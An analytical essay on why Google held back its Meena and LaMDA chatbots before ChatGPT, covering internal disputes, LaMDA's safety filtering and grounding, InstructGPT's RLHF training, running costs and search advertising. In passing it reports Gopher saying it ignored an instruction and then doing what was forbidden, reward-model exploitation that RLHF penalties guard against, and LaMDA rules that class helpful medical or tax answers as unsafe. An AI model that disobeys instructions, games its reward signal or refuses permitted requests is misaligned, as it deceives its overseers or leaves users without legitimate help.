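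Most of the people who told the Journal about these refusals did so anonymously, and De Freitas and Shazeer declined to be interviewed. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020 and a co-author of the Meena paper, spoke by name. He said that the team would have accepted a limited release, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, and that Google's leaders rejected this under the AI Principles. Google did not deny his account. A spokesman said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews, that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years, and that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day.

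The request to put the chatbot into Assistant got further than the others. The Assistant team ran experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, but executives stopped short of a public demo. Google was evidently willing to show the chatbot in public when it could check every word in advance. In May 2021 Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's annual developer conference by playing two recorded conversations, in which it spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Researchers had prepared them only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai.

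By then De Freitas and Shazeer were preparing to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies that November. Its service, Character.AI, lets people create and talk to chatbots that play famous figures such as Socrates or stock characters such as a psychologist. Shazeer later said the two had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

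Their departure shows that the disagreement was serious and that two people who knew the system well thought the public should have it. They may still have been wrong about the risks, since they had spent years working on the chatbot and would naturally have wanted people to use it.

### The paper that Google asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw

While this dispute went on in private, Google got into a public one about the same technology. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, had written a paper called *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues inside and outside the company. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft. Gebru and her co-authors warned that training large language models uses a great deal of energy and favours rich organisations, and that the models learn from too much text for anyone to check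 it properly for racist or otherwise abusive language. They argued that the models also draw research effort away from systems that might really understand language. They warned, too, that the models write so fluently that people can easily use them to deceive others, and readers can miss their mistakes. As an example of accidental harm, the draft cited a Palestinian man who was arrested after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them" in 2017.

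Both sides agree that Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper (Fortune, 2020), but they disagree about whether she then resigned. According to Data Center Dynamics, Gebru said she had told Google that she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and that without that discussion she would resign after an appropriate amount of time. Google replied that it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation at once and cut off her email. She said on Twitter that the company had fired her over a message she had sent to a group for women and their allies at Google's AI lab. In an email to her quoted by NDTV, Google said parts of that message were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

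Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote in an email to staff, quoted by VentureBeat, that the authors had submitted the paper to a conference before Google finished reviewing it. He said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Gebru had threatened to leave unless the company met her conditions, and added, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

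MIT Technology Review noted that the paper cited 128 works, an unusually long list. Gebru's co-author Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that the conference would review the paper anyway. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of their literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving and Google chose the date, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether she resigned or was fired.

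The affair made a public chatbot a greater risk to Google's reputation. After December 2020, a racist reply would have been more than a technical failure, because Google's own ethics researcher had warned about the problem in a paper that Google had tried to withdraw. Current and former employees told the Journal that such controversies left executives wary of public demos.

However, Google was already cautious before the affair, since it had declined to offer a Meena demo ten months earlier. Fear for its reputation also did not make Google avoid language models in general. It objected to the criticism and kept using BERT in Search.

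### Blake Lemoine and the release that may have been planned for 2022

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded from his conversations with LaMDA that it was sentient. He published some of the conversations and compared LaMDA to a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Google put him on leave in June 2022 and then fired him, saying that he had violated its employment and data-security policies. Google said in a statement reported by Michigan Public (2022) that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed to be alive.

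Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference but decided against it after his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. If that is true, it is strong evidence for the reputation view, because a claim that a chatbot has feelings embarrasses its maker without showing that the chatbot has harmed any user.

Lemoine is the only source the Journal names for this story, though, and he plays a central role in it. 9to5Google reports that at the conference Google announced LaMDA 2 and an app called AI Test Kitchen, in which "small groups of people" could try it. The app may have replaced a more ambitious plan or been the plan all along. When it opened in August, users could talk to LaMDA only within a few set scenarios.

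After his dismissal, Lemoine also said that LaMDA gave prejudiced replies. *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) reports his claims that it suggested going for fried chicken and waffles when he asked it to imitate a Black man from Georgia, and that it described Muslims as more violent than Christians. Google answered that LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews and that the company was taking a "restrained, careful approach". Lemoine had a grievance against his former employer, so his word alone does not establish how often LaMDA produced such replies. But one employee with a few transcripts had kept Google in the news for weeks, which gave its managers some idea of the bad publicity that might follow if millions of people used LaMDA.

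### What executives said before and after ChatGPT

Until ChatGPT appeared, Google's public explanations were about harm to other people. In 2020 the company cited safety and bias. When it presented LaMDA in May 2021, two of its vice presidents wrote that minimising such risks was their "highest priority". On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT went online, James Manyika, the senior vice president for technology and society, still told a conference that Google had to be thoughtful about an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*).

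About a week later, staff at a company-wide meeting asked Google's executives whether the company had missed an opportunity. CNBC obtained an account of the answers, which other outlets repeated. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, Pichai and Dean said Google had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk". Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* adds that they feared a chatbot's mistakes would damage people's trust in Google's other products. Dean said the company wanted to use language models more prominently in its products, instead of keeping them "under the covers, which is where we’ve been using them to date". He also warned that such models make things up when they are unsure of an answer.

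The people involved have since spoken more frankly. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), Shazeer recalled that the chatbot had been a sensation inside Google, and that he and De Freitas had realised there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". According to Business Insider's *Sergey Brin says he doesn't think Google engineers use AI for coding*, the Google co-founder said in 2024 that the company had been too "timid" about its first language models, which it had kept back because of their errors and the "embarrassing things" they said. He went further at Stanford University in December 2025, saying that Google was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Brin, 2025, transcript of *Google Origins and AI Futures*).

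The December 2022 meeting carries particular weight because Pichai and Dean were explaining a current decision to people who could check much of what they said. But they were answering a question about competition, and employees who fear that a rival is overtaking them will want to hear about the company's interests. Their answer also explains why Google was holding back that month, and is weaker evidence about the refusals of 2020, when no rival had a popular chatbot and Google had not yet fallen out with Gebru or Lemoine. It therefore does not show that the early statements were a cover story.

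Later accounts have their own distortions. When Shazeer said that large companies could not launch anything fun, he was running a startup and speaking to a partner at a venture capital firm that had invested in it. Brin's admission that Google was too scared to release a chatbot is more believable because it counts against his own company, but it also flatters Google by implying that it had one worth releasing. LeCun's remark that Google and Meta were able but unwilling also flatters the companies that came second. NDTV reports that Pichai made a similar point in October 2025, when he said that Google had been working on its own chatbot and credited OpenAI with releasing one first. In his 2026 account, he emphasized the chatbot's toxicity more than the company's fear.

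Brin gave other reasons besides fear. Just before the remark about dumb things, he told the Stanford audience that Google had "messed up" by investing too little after it published the transformer and by not taking the technology seriously enough. Fear of embarrassment can delay the release of a finished chatbot, but it does not explain why a company would spend too little on building one. Later in the talk, a student asked how young entrepreneurs could avoid earlier mistakes. Brin cited Google Glass, the computerised spectacles that he had tried to sell before they were cheap or polished enough, and advised the student to develop an idea fully before showing it off. He thus regretted launching Glass too early and a chatbot too late, and knowing how each turned out must have influenced both judgments.

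### Reputation and concern for users

Fear for a company's reputation may be how concern for users reaches the people who make decisions, rather than a separate motive. If an engineer reports that a chatbot invents medical facts, a manager may worry about patients or about headlines, but either way the company doesn't release it. Google's AI Principles tied the two concerns more closely together, because the company had publicly promised that its AI would be safe and fair, and a harmful product would show that it had broken that promise.

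Fear for reputation can be distinguished from concern for users only where the risks of embarrassment and harm differed, and Google's record includes a few such cases. Giving a small number of outside researchers access to its models would have put very few people at risk, but it could have produced embarrassing findings, as it did when OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2. According to the Journal, Google did not give researchers this access. Fear for its reputation explains that better than concern for users does, though Google may also have wanted to keep its methods from competitors.

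The Independent reported that Google said it already used technology from the LaMDA project in search, for example to recognise when a person might need help and direct them to an organisation that could provide it. A mistake in that task could matter far more than a silly joke from a chatbot, but hardly anyone would notice it, and nobody could post it as a quotation. If Google had been thinking only of harm to users, it is not obvious that it would have considered this use more acceptable than a chatbot that pretends to be Pluto.

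Google could reasonably reply that a system that only decides when to show a helpline can do few things, and engineers can test them all in advance. A chatbot can produce any sentence, and people who trust Google may act on what it tells them. Dean made roughly this point to staff when he singled out bias, toxicity and safety as particular concerns in search. On this reading, Google's reputation was at stake because users relied on the company, so protecting its reputation also meant protecting them.

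Google probably had both motives, but they were sometimes reasons to do different things. Concern for users would have been a reason to let outsiders look for the chatbot's faults early, while fear of embarrassment was a reason to show as little as possible until it was ready. Google mostly kept the chatbot from outsiders until AI Test Kitchen opened in 2022. Its standards also changed after a rival went first. In early 2023 it told the Journal that, given the excitement about chatbots, it wanted to get its chatbot Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect.

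### Companies with less to lose

If concern for its reputation held Google back, similar people with similar technology but no famous brand should have released a chatbot sooner. De Freitas and Shazeer did, opening Character.AI to users in 2022, within about a year of leaving Google. Shazeer told Wang that a chatbot that acts as a doctor is slow to launch because it has to avoid false information, whereas one that acts as a friend is entertainment, where making things up is "a feature". A startup could choose a product for which errors hardly mattered, but Google could not so easily persuade the public to treat its answers as fiction.

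The two men's release of a chatbot after leaving Google is the closest thing to an experiment in this episode, though not a clean one. They left because they wanted to release one, so it is unsurprising that they did. Their startup also had no search advertising to protect, so its success doesn't show whether Google feared for its reputation or its income.

The reputation view explains Meta's behavior less easily. Meta also had billions of users, and LeCun had seen it resist releasing research because of legal risk and possible public backlash. Yet it published a downloadable rival to Meena in 2020, and in 2022 it let the public try two language models under its own name. *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’* (Carpenter, 2023) reports that one of them, the chatbot BlenderBot 3, was at times incoherent, offensive or prone to conspiracy theories, and brought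 Meta a wave of bad press. It also reports that the other, Galactica, a model for scientific writing, did so badly that Meta withdrew the demo after three days.

Meta's experience suggests that Google was right to expect bad publicity, but that a large company could choose to risk it. Google may have had more to lose because people used it to find answers, whereas they used Facebook mainly to see other people's posts. A language model that produced false statements therefore threatened Google's main product more directly. If so, the fear was specific to companies that sell reliable information, and LeCun's argument about established companies in general is too broad.

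The view is weakest at explaining why small labs also waited. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, when few people outside the field had heard of the company, and gave misuse as the reason. Anthropic, an even newer company, let only partner companies test its model Claude in late 2022. OpenAI also took 29 months after offering GPT-3 to approved users to offer ChatGPT to everyone, though it had no trusted search engine to endanger and its main business was selling access to language models. Google's fear for its reputation can help explain why OpenAI released a popular chatbot first, but not why OpenAI waited until November 2022.

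## The view that the models were not fit for the public

Both small and large labs may have waited because their models were not good enough. A pretrained model continues a text, whereas the public would expect a chatbot to answer questions, get most facts right and not insult anyone. On this view, labs could not build a usable chatbot until the necessary training methods arrived in 2021 and 2022. Google and OpenAI both published detailed measurements of such methods in early 2022, so outsiders can test this explanation better than claims about what executives feared.

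### Continuing a text and answering a question

One of OpenAI's examples was a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. According to The Decoder, GPT-3 responded with more requests: explain gravity to a six-year-old, explain relativity, explain the Big Bang. This is a reasonable continuation of the text, since such a request could easily come from a list of school exercises, but it is useless as an answer. InstructGPT, a further-trained GPT-3, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, called predicting the next word "very different" from safely doing the task a user wants.

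Making a model bigger did not solve this problem. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) described DeepMind's Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3. When they typed "What am I thinking?", Gopher wrote a diary entry by someone lying awake on a Friday night. On a second try it wrote something like a blog post about the Golden Globes.

The researchers got around much of the difficulty simply by putting a text in front of the user's question. The text described Gopher as a respectful, polite conversation partner and began a conversation with an imaginary user, which Gopher then carried on because that was the most likely continuation. They also tried fine-tuning Gopher on dialogue, which was closer to how Google had made Meena. Human raters compared the prompted and fine-tuned versions 1,400 times and preferred each about half the time. OpenAI had already shown that GPT-3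 could learn a task from text in its prompt, so a lab could have built a passable conversational model in 2020 without any new training method.

However, the prompted Gopher was unreliable. Its answers included the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open women's tennis final and an error in a well-known equation, followed by a claim that it had no uncertainty about them. In a separate project, researchers used Gopher to generate hostile questions, and the prompted version responded with insults to the user and discriminatory jokes. Sometimes its output stated that it was ignoring an instruction, then did what the instruction forbade. Rae and colleagues noted that another group had found much the same with a different model, where a prompt alone produced an interesting assistant but did not make it robust.

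Meena could hold a conversation in January 2020, so chatbots did not have to wait for new methods to do that. It is more plausible that they had to wait because nobody could rely on what the earlier models would write.

### How LaMDA chose and checked its replies

Google tried to make its chatbot LaMDA more reliable. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Google's earlier chatbot Meena, and was pretrained on 1.56 trillion words, half of them from conversations on public forums. Further training, described in the LaMDA paper of January 2022, taught the same model both to write replies and to judge them.

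For each turn of a conversation, LaMDA wrote several candidate replies. After each candidate, the program added the name of a quality, such as "unsafe" or "interesting", and the model predicted the rating that a person would give. The program discarded candidates with a low predicted safety score and ranked the rest by this sum:

$$3\,P(\text{sensible})+P(\text{specific})+P(\text{interesting})$$

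Each P is the model's estimate of how likely raters were to say yes. The user saw only the candidate with the highest total. The researchers gave sensibleness triple weight because that worked well on all their measures.

Google collected 8,000 conversations containing about 48,000 replies to teach LaMDA what people considered unsafe. Participants chatted normally in some, raised sensitive topics in others, and in the rest tried to provoke the chatbot into breaking Google's rules. Three raters then checked each reply. The rules banned slurs, gore and instructions for violence, but also medical advice, advice about taxes or investments, and opinions for or against a political candidate. An accurate and helpful answer could therefore count as unsafe, and a chatbot that followed these rules would have refused much of what people might want from it.

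A safety filter does little to stop ordinary false statements, so Google also gave LaMDA a search system, a calculator and a translator. Crowdworkers looked up the claims LaMDA made in conversations and rewrote its replies to match what they found. Google trained LaMDA on about 40,000 such turns. LaMDA learned to draft a reply, write a search query about it, read the result, and then either search again or send a revised reply.

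In one conversation, a Google researcher asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA drafted a reply claiming that Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career was over before her first solo exhibitions. Two searches found nothing to support this, so LaMDA dropped the claim and wrote instead that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, with a link to a museum's website.

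### Scale and safety

Google tested LaMDA in several sizes, before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the share of replies that raters judged to have each quality. The groundedness figures cover only replies that made factual claims.

| Quality | Pretrained, 2 billion parameters | Pretrained, 137 billion | Fine-tuned, 2 billion | Fine-tuned, 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 76.6% | 80.2% | 81.8% | 92.3% |
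| Specific | 46.5% | 49.8% | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 10.8% | 15.8% | 23.4% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 84.8% | 88.0% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Grounded | 45.0% | 57.9% | 53.0% | 73.2% |

Google also had crowdworkers write replies to samples of the same conversations, with access to search tools. The fine-tuned model's replies were more interesting than theirs, though Google Research pointed out that the crowdworkers had little incentive to be witty. The model remained far behind them on safety and groundedness.

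Making the pretrained model almost 70 times larger reduced unsafe replies only from 15.2% to 12%. Fine-tuning the large model reduced them to 4.8%, and even the smallest fine-tuned model was safer than the largest pretrained one. Size alone helped little because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word of whatever text it is given. The training text includes both kind and vicious writing, so a larger network gets better at continuing both. Similarly, larger versions of Gopher continued toxic prompts with more toxic text, until the effect levelled off at around seven billion parameters. With the prompt that asked for politeness, toxicity no longer rose with size.

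Labs therefore could not rely on size alone to make a chatbot safe. They had to decide what counted as safe, collect human judgments and train the model on them.

Google published examples that show the effect of this work. Asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the pretrained model answered "Uranium," while the fine-tuned model told the user to see a doctor. When the pretrained model played Mount Everest and a user asked how tall it was, it replied that the user was probably not worthy of such information. Raters found 18% of its replies in this role helpful, compared with 65% of the fine-tuned model's.

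It is harder to say whether 95.2% was safe enough for the public. Google took its test questions from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot, so ordinary users would have seen fewer bad replies. But many people would also have tried to provoke it after a public release, and roughly one reply in 21 on this test still broke a rule. More than a quarter of the replies with factual claims had no known source to support them. In one conversation, LaMDA correctly said that there was no evidence that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, then said a few turns later that he had brought back Moon rocks. Google Research described its method as a recipe that might eventually lead to versions ready for specific products. These measurements, which predate ChatGPT, support Google's claim that it had unsolved problems.

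### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

On 27 January 2022, within a week of Google's post about LaMDA, OpenAI made InstructGPT the standard language model on its API. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the change, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the method in March. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

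1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, from best to worst. Rankings for 33,000 prompts trained the reward model, the second model that RLHF relies on.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model on another 31,000 prompts.

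The second step turns opinions into numbers. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r, and training minimises this quantity:

$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, θ stands for the reward model's parameters, and E is the average over all the comparisons. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other. K is the number of answers the contractor ranked. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons.

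A language model that only chased high scores might find odd answers that fool the reward model. In the third step, OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the new model and the model from the first step are to write the same answer. The further the new model drifts towards answers that the earlier one would rarely have written, the larger the penalty, and β sets the penalty's weight. OpenAI also mixed in some of the original pretraining text, because the model otherwise got worse at some academic tests.

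Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, although The Decoder described it as having only 1.3 billion. Raters preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when the researchers began GPT-3's prompt with a carefully chosen set of examples. A good prompt thus made up part of the difference, as it had with Gopher.

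Most of the test prompts came from people already using an earlier version of InstructGPT, which could have favored it, but the results were similar for prompts that customers had written for the ordinary GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

InstructGPT was also more accurate. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It improved less on safety. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of bias. During training, the contractors put helpfulness first even when a request might be harmful. OpenAI warned that a model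 trained to follow instructions might be easier to misuse, because it would also follow harmful ones.

InstructGPT therefore better explains why an earlier chatbot would have frustrated people than why it would have endangered them. It also explains only part of OpenAI's delay. OpenAI had offered API customers an early version that followed instructions, trained only on the contractors' written answers, since January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared. The version trained with RLHF had been the standard one for ten months by then.

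### Pichai's explanation

In a 2026 interview with Cheeky Pint, Sundar Pichai said Google restricted LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen because of toxicity and because it lacked a complete RLHF version. He added that Google's habit of measuring search quality may have led it to hold new products to a higher standard, and that the company was already working out how to release the chatbot.

The LaMDA paper describes no reinforcement learning, which supports the narrowest part of this account. Google used human ratings mainly to pick the best of several replies. It also used the model's predicted ratings to select 800,000 good turns from its conversation data, then trained LaMDA to write more like them. RLHF, by contrast, rewards a model directly for what it writes.

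But the paper does not suggest that Google needed RLHF to make LaMDA less toxic. By January 2022, Google had shown that fine-tuning lowered LaMDA's average score on an automatic toxicity test from 0.19 to 0.14, or by about a quarter, on a set of sensitive questions. OpenAI reported a reduction of about the same size for InstructGPT, but the two tests used different questions and measures, so they don't show which method worked better.

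Pichai may have seen a version without that treatment. The people who collected LaMDA's safety conversations talked to it without filters, and Google warned them that it might say inappropriate things. Pichai did not say when he saw the chatbot or which version it was, so his remark could be true of an early LaMDA even if it is misleading about the one in the paper. His remark about Google's higher standard is easier to accept, because the company's rules were strict enough to class tax advice as unsafe.

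RLHF also predated 2022. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Alphabet, Google's parent company, already owned DeepMind, so it employed people who had helped to develop the method. In 2019 Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. With only 5,000 human comparisons, they taught a model to continue texts in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Summarising took 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that this pleased raters who judged by simple rules of thumb.

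OpenAI published further work on summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method for InstructGPT followed these two projects. Google's researchers could have read about the method more than two years before ChatGPT was released. It was not yet a finished solution, because nobody had shown that it worked for the full range of things people might ask. Showing this was InstructGPT's main contribution. Even so, a company that badly wanted to release a chatbot had good reason to try the method sooner.

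### Whether labs lacked the methods because they did not plan to release

On a different reading of the last point, the methods were missing because the labs were cautious. A lab that regards its model as research has less reason than one planning to offer a chatbot to find out what people would ask and train the model to answer. It can then truthfully say that the model is not ready.

The small amount of computing needed for the extra training supports this view. OpenAI reported that the extra training for InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computing and data that went into pretraining. Google pretrained the largest LaMDA on 1,024 chips for almost 58 days, then fine-tuned it on 64 chips in 36 hours, using about a six-hundredth of the chip time. Human ratings were harder to get, and Google Research called collecting them expensive, slow and complex, but any company with the money to build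 these models could afford to hire some raters.

Customers were hard to replace as a source of training prompts. People seldom gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions, so OpenAI's contractors had to write the first ones, basing some on what API applicants had said they wanted to do. OpenAI trained an early model on these instructions, let customers try it, and then used their prompts to train the next model.

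Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 without such prompts, using FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks that Google researchers had rewritten as instructions in 2021. Raters preferred InstructGPT to this model 78% of the time. The academic tasks were mostly ones that a computer can mark, such as classifying texts and answering factual questions. These made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Google was thus already teaching models to follow instructions, but on tasks that poorly matched what paying users wanted. Similarly, Pichai thought OpenAI had been lucky to see its models' rapid progress in programming through its work with the code-hosting company GitHub, and that this may have been "a signal we were missing".

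Rae and colleagues at DeepMind argued more generally that it is unclear what safe behaviour means for a language model until its application is known. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, for example, but a translation program may have to reproduce it. The researchers therefore thought developers could deal with many harms better after pretraining, through fine-tuning, monitoring and controlled or staged release. By that reasoning, Gopher could not become fit for the public while DeepMind had no public use in mind for it.

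The LaMDA project fits this reading less well. De Freitas and Shazeer, who had pressed Google for years to release the chatbot, co-wrote its paper, much of which is about making the chatbot safe and accurate. It still fell well short of human performance even though people who wanted it released had worked on the problem with considerable resources, so the difficulties were real and did not come from a lack of interest.

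OpenAI's experience, however, suggests that a model did not have to be fit for the public before outsiders could use it. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, when the model still responded to requests by writing more requests, and developed InstructGPT partly from its customers' prompts. This was possible because the first customers were approved programmers, who could work around the faults. Google could have made the same kind of limited release but chose not to. Its chatbot was unfit for the general public in 2020 and probably in 2021, but by keeping outsiders away Google also gave up one of the best ways to improve it.

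## The view that there was no good business case

OpenAI sold programmers access to a model with obvious faults, while Google did not let outsiders use its chatbot. Perhaps OpenAI needed the money and Google did not expect to make any. People who say there was no business case for a chatbot usually mean that nobody knew what product to build, that the models cost too much to run, or that a chatbot threatened Google's search advertising. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company may have a good product in mind that it cannot afford to run, or one that is cheap to run but would hurt a more profitable business.

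### Whether anyone knew what to build

When OpenAI (2020) announced the GPT-3 API on 11 June 2020, it left customers to decide what to use the model for. They could send in any text and get back a continuation, and OpenAI suggested trying this on "virtually any English language task". It hoped for products that were hard to imagine at the time. Reddit, one of the first customers, was exploring whether the model could help moderate its forums, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

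Microsoft had been no surer a little earlier. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified about a visit to OpenAI's offices in 2026, during a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against both companies. KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial reported that Scott saw a robot that could solve a Rubik's cube but nothing that matched Microsoft's commercial interests. Scott was a well-informed buyer, so his testimony is useful evidence, but it also helped Microsoft defend itself against Musk's accusation that it had helped turn a charity into a business.

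By 2021 there were more ideas for how to use the models. In March of that year more than 300 apps used GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. At Google, De Freitas and Shazeer had been proposing uses for their chatbot in search and in Google Assistant since 2020. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, told the Journal that the company had been holding internal demonstrations of search tools with written answers since early 2022. Fox Business reports that Google thought these tools were most useful for questions with no single right answer, and that some of them recommended restaurants that did not exist. By then Google had a product in mind but had difficulty getting it to work.

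A milder form of the claim is easier to defend: Google knew several things a language model might do, but it may not have known that millions of people would want to talk to one by typing into a nearly empty page. In his 2026 interview with Cheeky Pint, Pichai compared ChatGPT to YouTube, which appeared while Google was working on its own video search. He argued that consumer internet companies should expect such surprises because so many people are trying out ideas at once.

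### What one answer cost

OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of what a chatbot would have cost to run. It charged 6 cents per 1,000 tokens for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, for almost two years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and OpenAI's *Language models* equates 1,000 of them with about 750 words. An answer of 500 tokens, or about 375 words, therefore cost a customer 3 cents. The price of the same answer fell to 1 cent on 1 September 2022, according to *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (Angela, 2022).

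Alphabet took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising, so its search revenue was between $141 billion and $283 billion. Assuming a round 3 trillion searches that year, or about 8 billion a day, an average Google search brought in between 4.7 and 9.4 cents. With 5 trillion searches, the range would be 2.8 to 5.7 cents.

At the older price, a GPT-3 answer would have cost between a third and two thirds of what the average search earned, assuming 3 trillion searches. A search company could perhaps have accepted that cost. But LaMDA generated 16 candidate replies for every one it showed, which multiplies the cost of generating text by 16.

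| Price per 1,000 tokens | One 500-token answer | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cents (GPT-3 until the end of August 2022) | 3 cents | 48 cents |
| 2 cents (GPT-3 from September 2022) | 1 cent | 16 cents |
| 0.2 cents (the ChatGPT model, early 2023) | 0.1 cents | 1.6 cents |

At 48 cents, each answer would have cost five to ten times what the search earned. Even after the price cut, it would have cost more than the search brought in.

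These figures could be well off in either direction. OpenAI's price may have been above or below its cost. Google may have paid less per reply, because it had its own chips, LaMDA was somewhat smaller than GPT-3, and most chat replies are much shorter than 375 words. But the estimate leaves out the cost of reading the prompt and the conversation so far, scoring candidate replies, and looking up facts. Google also had to pay for ordinary search out of the same revenue. And the average combines searches for things like car insurance, which advertisers pay a lot to appear beside, with the many searches that earn nothing.

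Though rough, the estimate shows that Google had a strong financial reason not to put a large chatbot into its search engine. Answering all 3 trillion searches with GPT-3 would have cost $90 billion a year at the older price, even with only one candidate per answer. A limited demo giving a million answers a day would have cost about $11 million a year, or $175 million (about 0.06% of Alphabet's revenue) with 16 candidates per answer. Cost therefore cannot explain why Google refused to let even a small group of outside researchers use Meena.

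The expense also fell quickly once a company had a reason to reduce it. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* reports that OpenAI cut the cost of ChatGPT by 90% in the first months after its release. By early 2023 OpenAI was selling that model for a tenth of the price of its largest InstructGPT model, which it rated about equal in performance. A company with no plans in 2021 to serve millions of people had little reason to look for such savings, so the high cost was partly a result of not releasing the models.

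### The threat to search advertising

Within days of ChatGPT's release, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* argued that Google would have a problem even if its chatbot stopped making mistakes. Google earns money when people click on ads beside search results. Someone who already has a complete answer has less reason to click on anything, and an ad right after it would feel pushy. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, said on a podcast that Google therefore did not really want people to "just get the answer to every problem".

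Levie was applying the innovator's dilemma, an idea from a book by the business scholar Clayton Christensen. A successful company listens to its best customers and invests where returns are highest. A new technology often starts out worse than the company's main product by the standards those customers care about, and earns less, so turning it down is sensible each time it comes up. Meanwhile, a newcomer with no such business to protect sells the technology to people who can tolerate its faults, improves it, and eventually takes the established company's customers. Good management can therefore lead to this result without anyone making an obvious mistake.

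Google's position in 2021 fits this description fairly well. Its chatbot was less accurate than its search engine, cost more per question and had no proven way to carry ads. It might also have upset the websites that search depends on, because fewer people would visit them if Google summarised their pages. Google was already in long-running disputes with news publishers. Fox Business reports that executives wanted any written answers in search to include links, partly to avoid angering website owners.

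Pichai replies that Google used the transformer almost at once. He said on Cheeky Pint that BERT and a later model, MUM, produced some of the biggest improvements in search quality of the period, and that people underestimate how much Google gained from them. This is a good answer to the claim that Google left the transformer unused, but it does little to answer the innovator's dilemma, which is about companies that eagerly adopt whatever improves their existing product. BERT improved search results without displacing the ads, while a chatbot might have replaced the page on which the ads appeared.

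The argument's main weakness is a lack of direct evidence. Levie ran a different company, and TheWrap was reasoning from Google's incentives. The Journal's sources said executives worried that a public demo could hurt search advertising, but they mentioned this together with the risk to Google's reputation, and a scandal that drove users away would have hurt advertising too. No public document from before ChatGPT shows a Google executive rejecting a chatbot because it would reduce clicks. Brin later admitted that Google had invested too little in the technology, which is consistent with the dilemma, but he attributed this to a failure to take the technology seriously enough.

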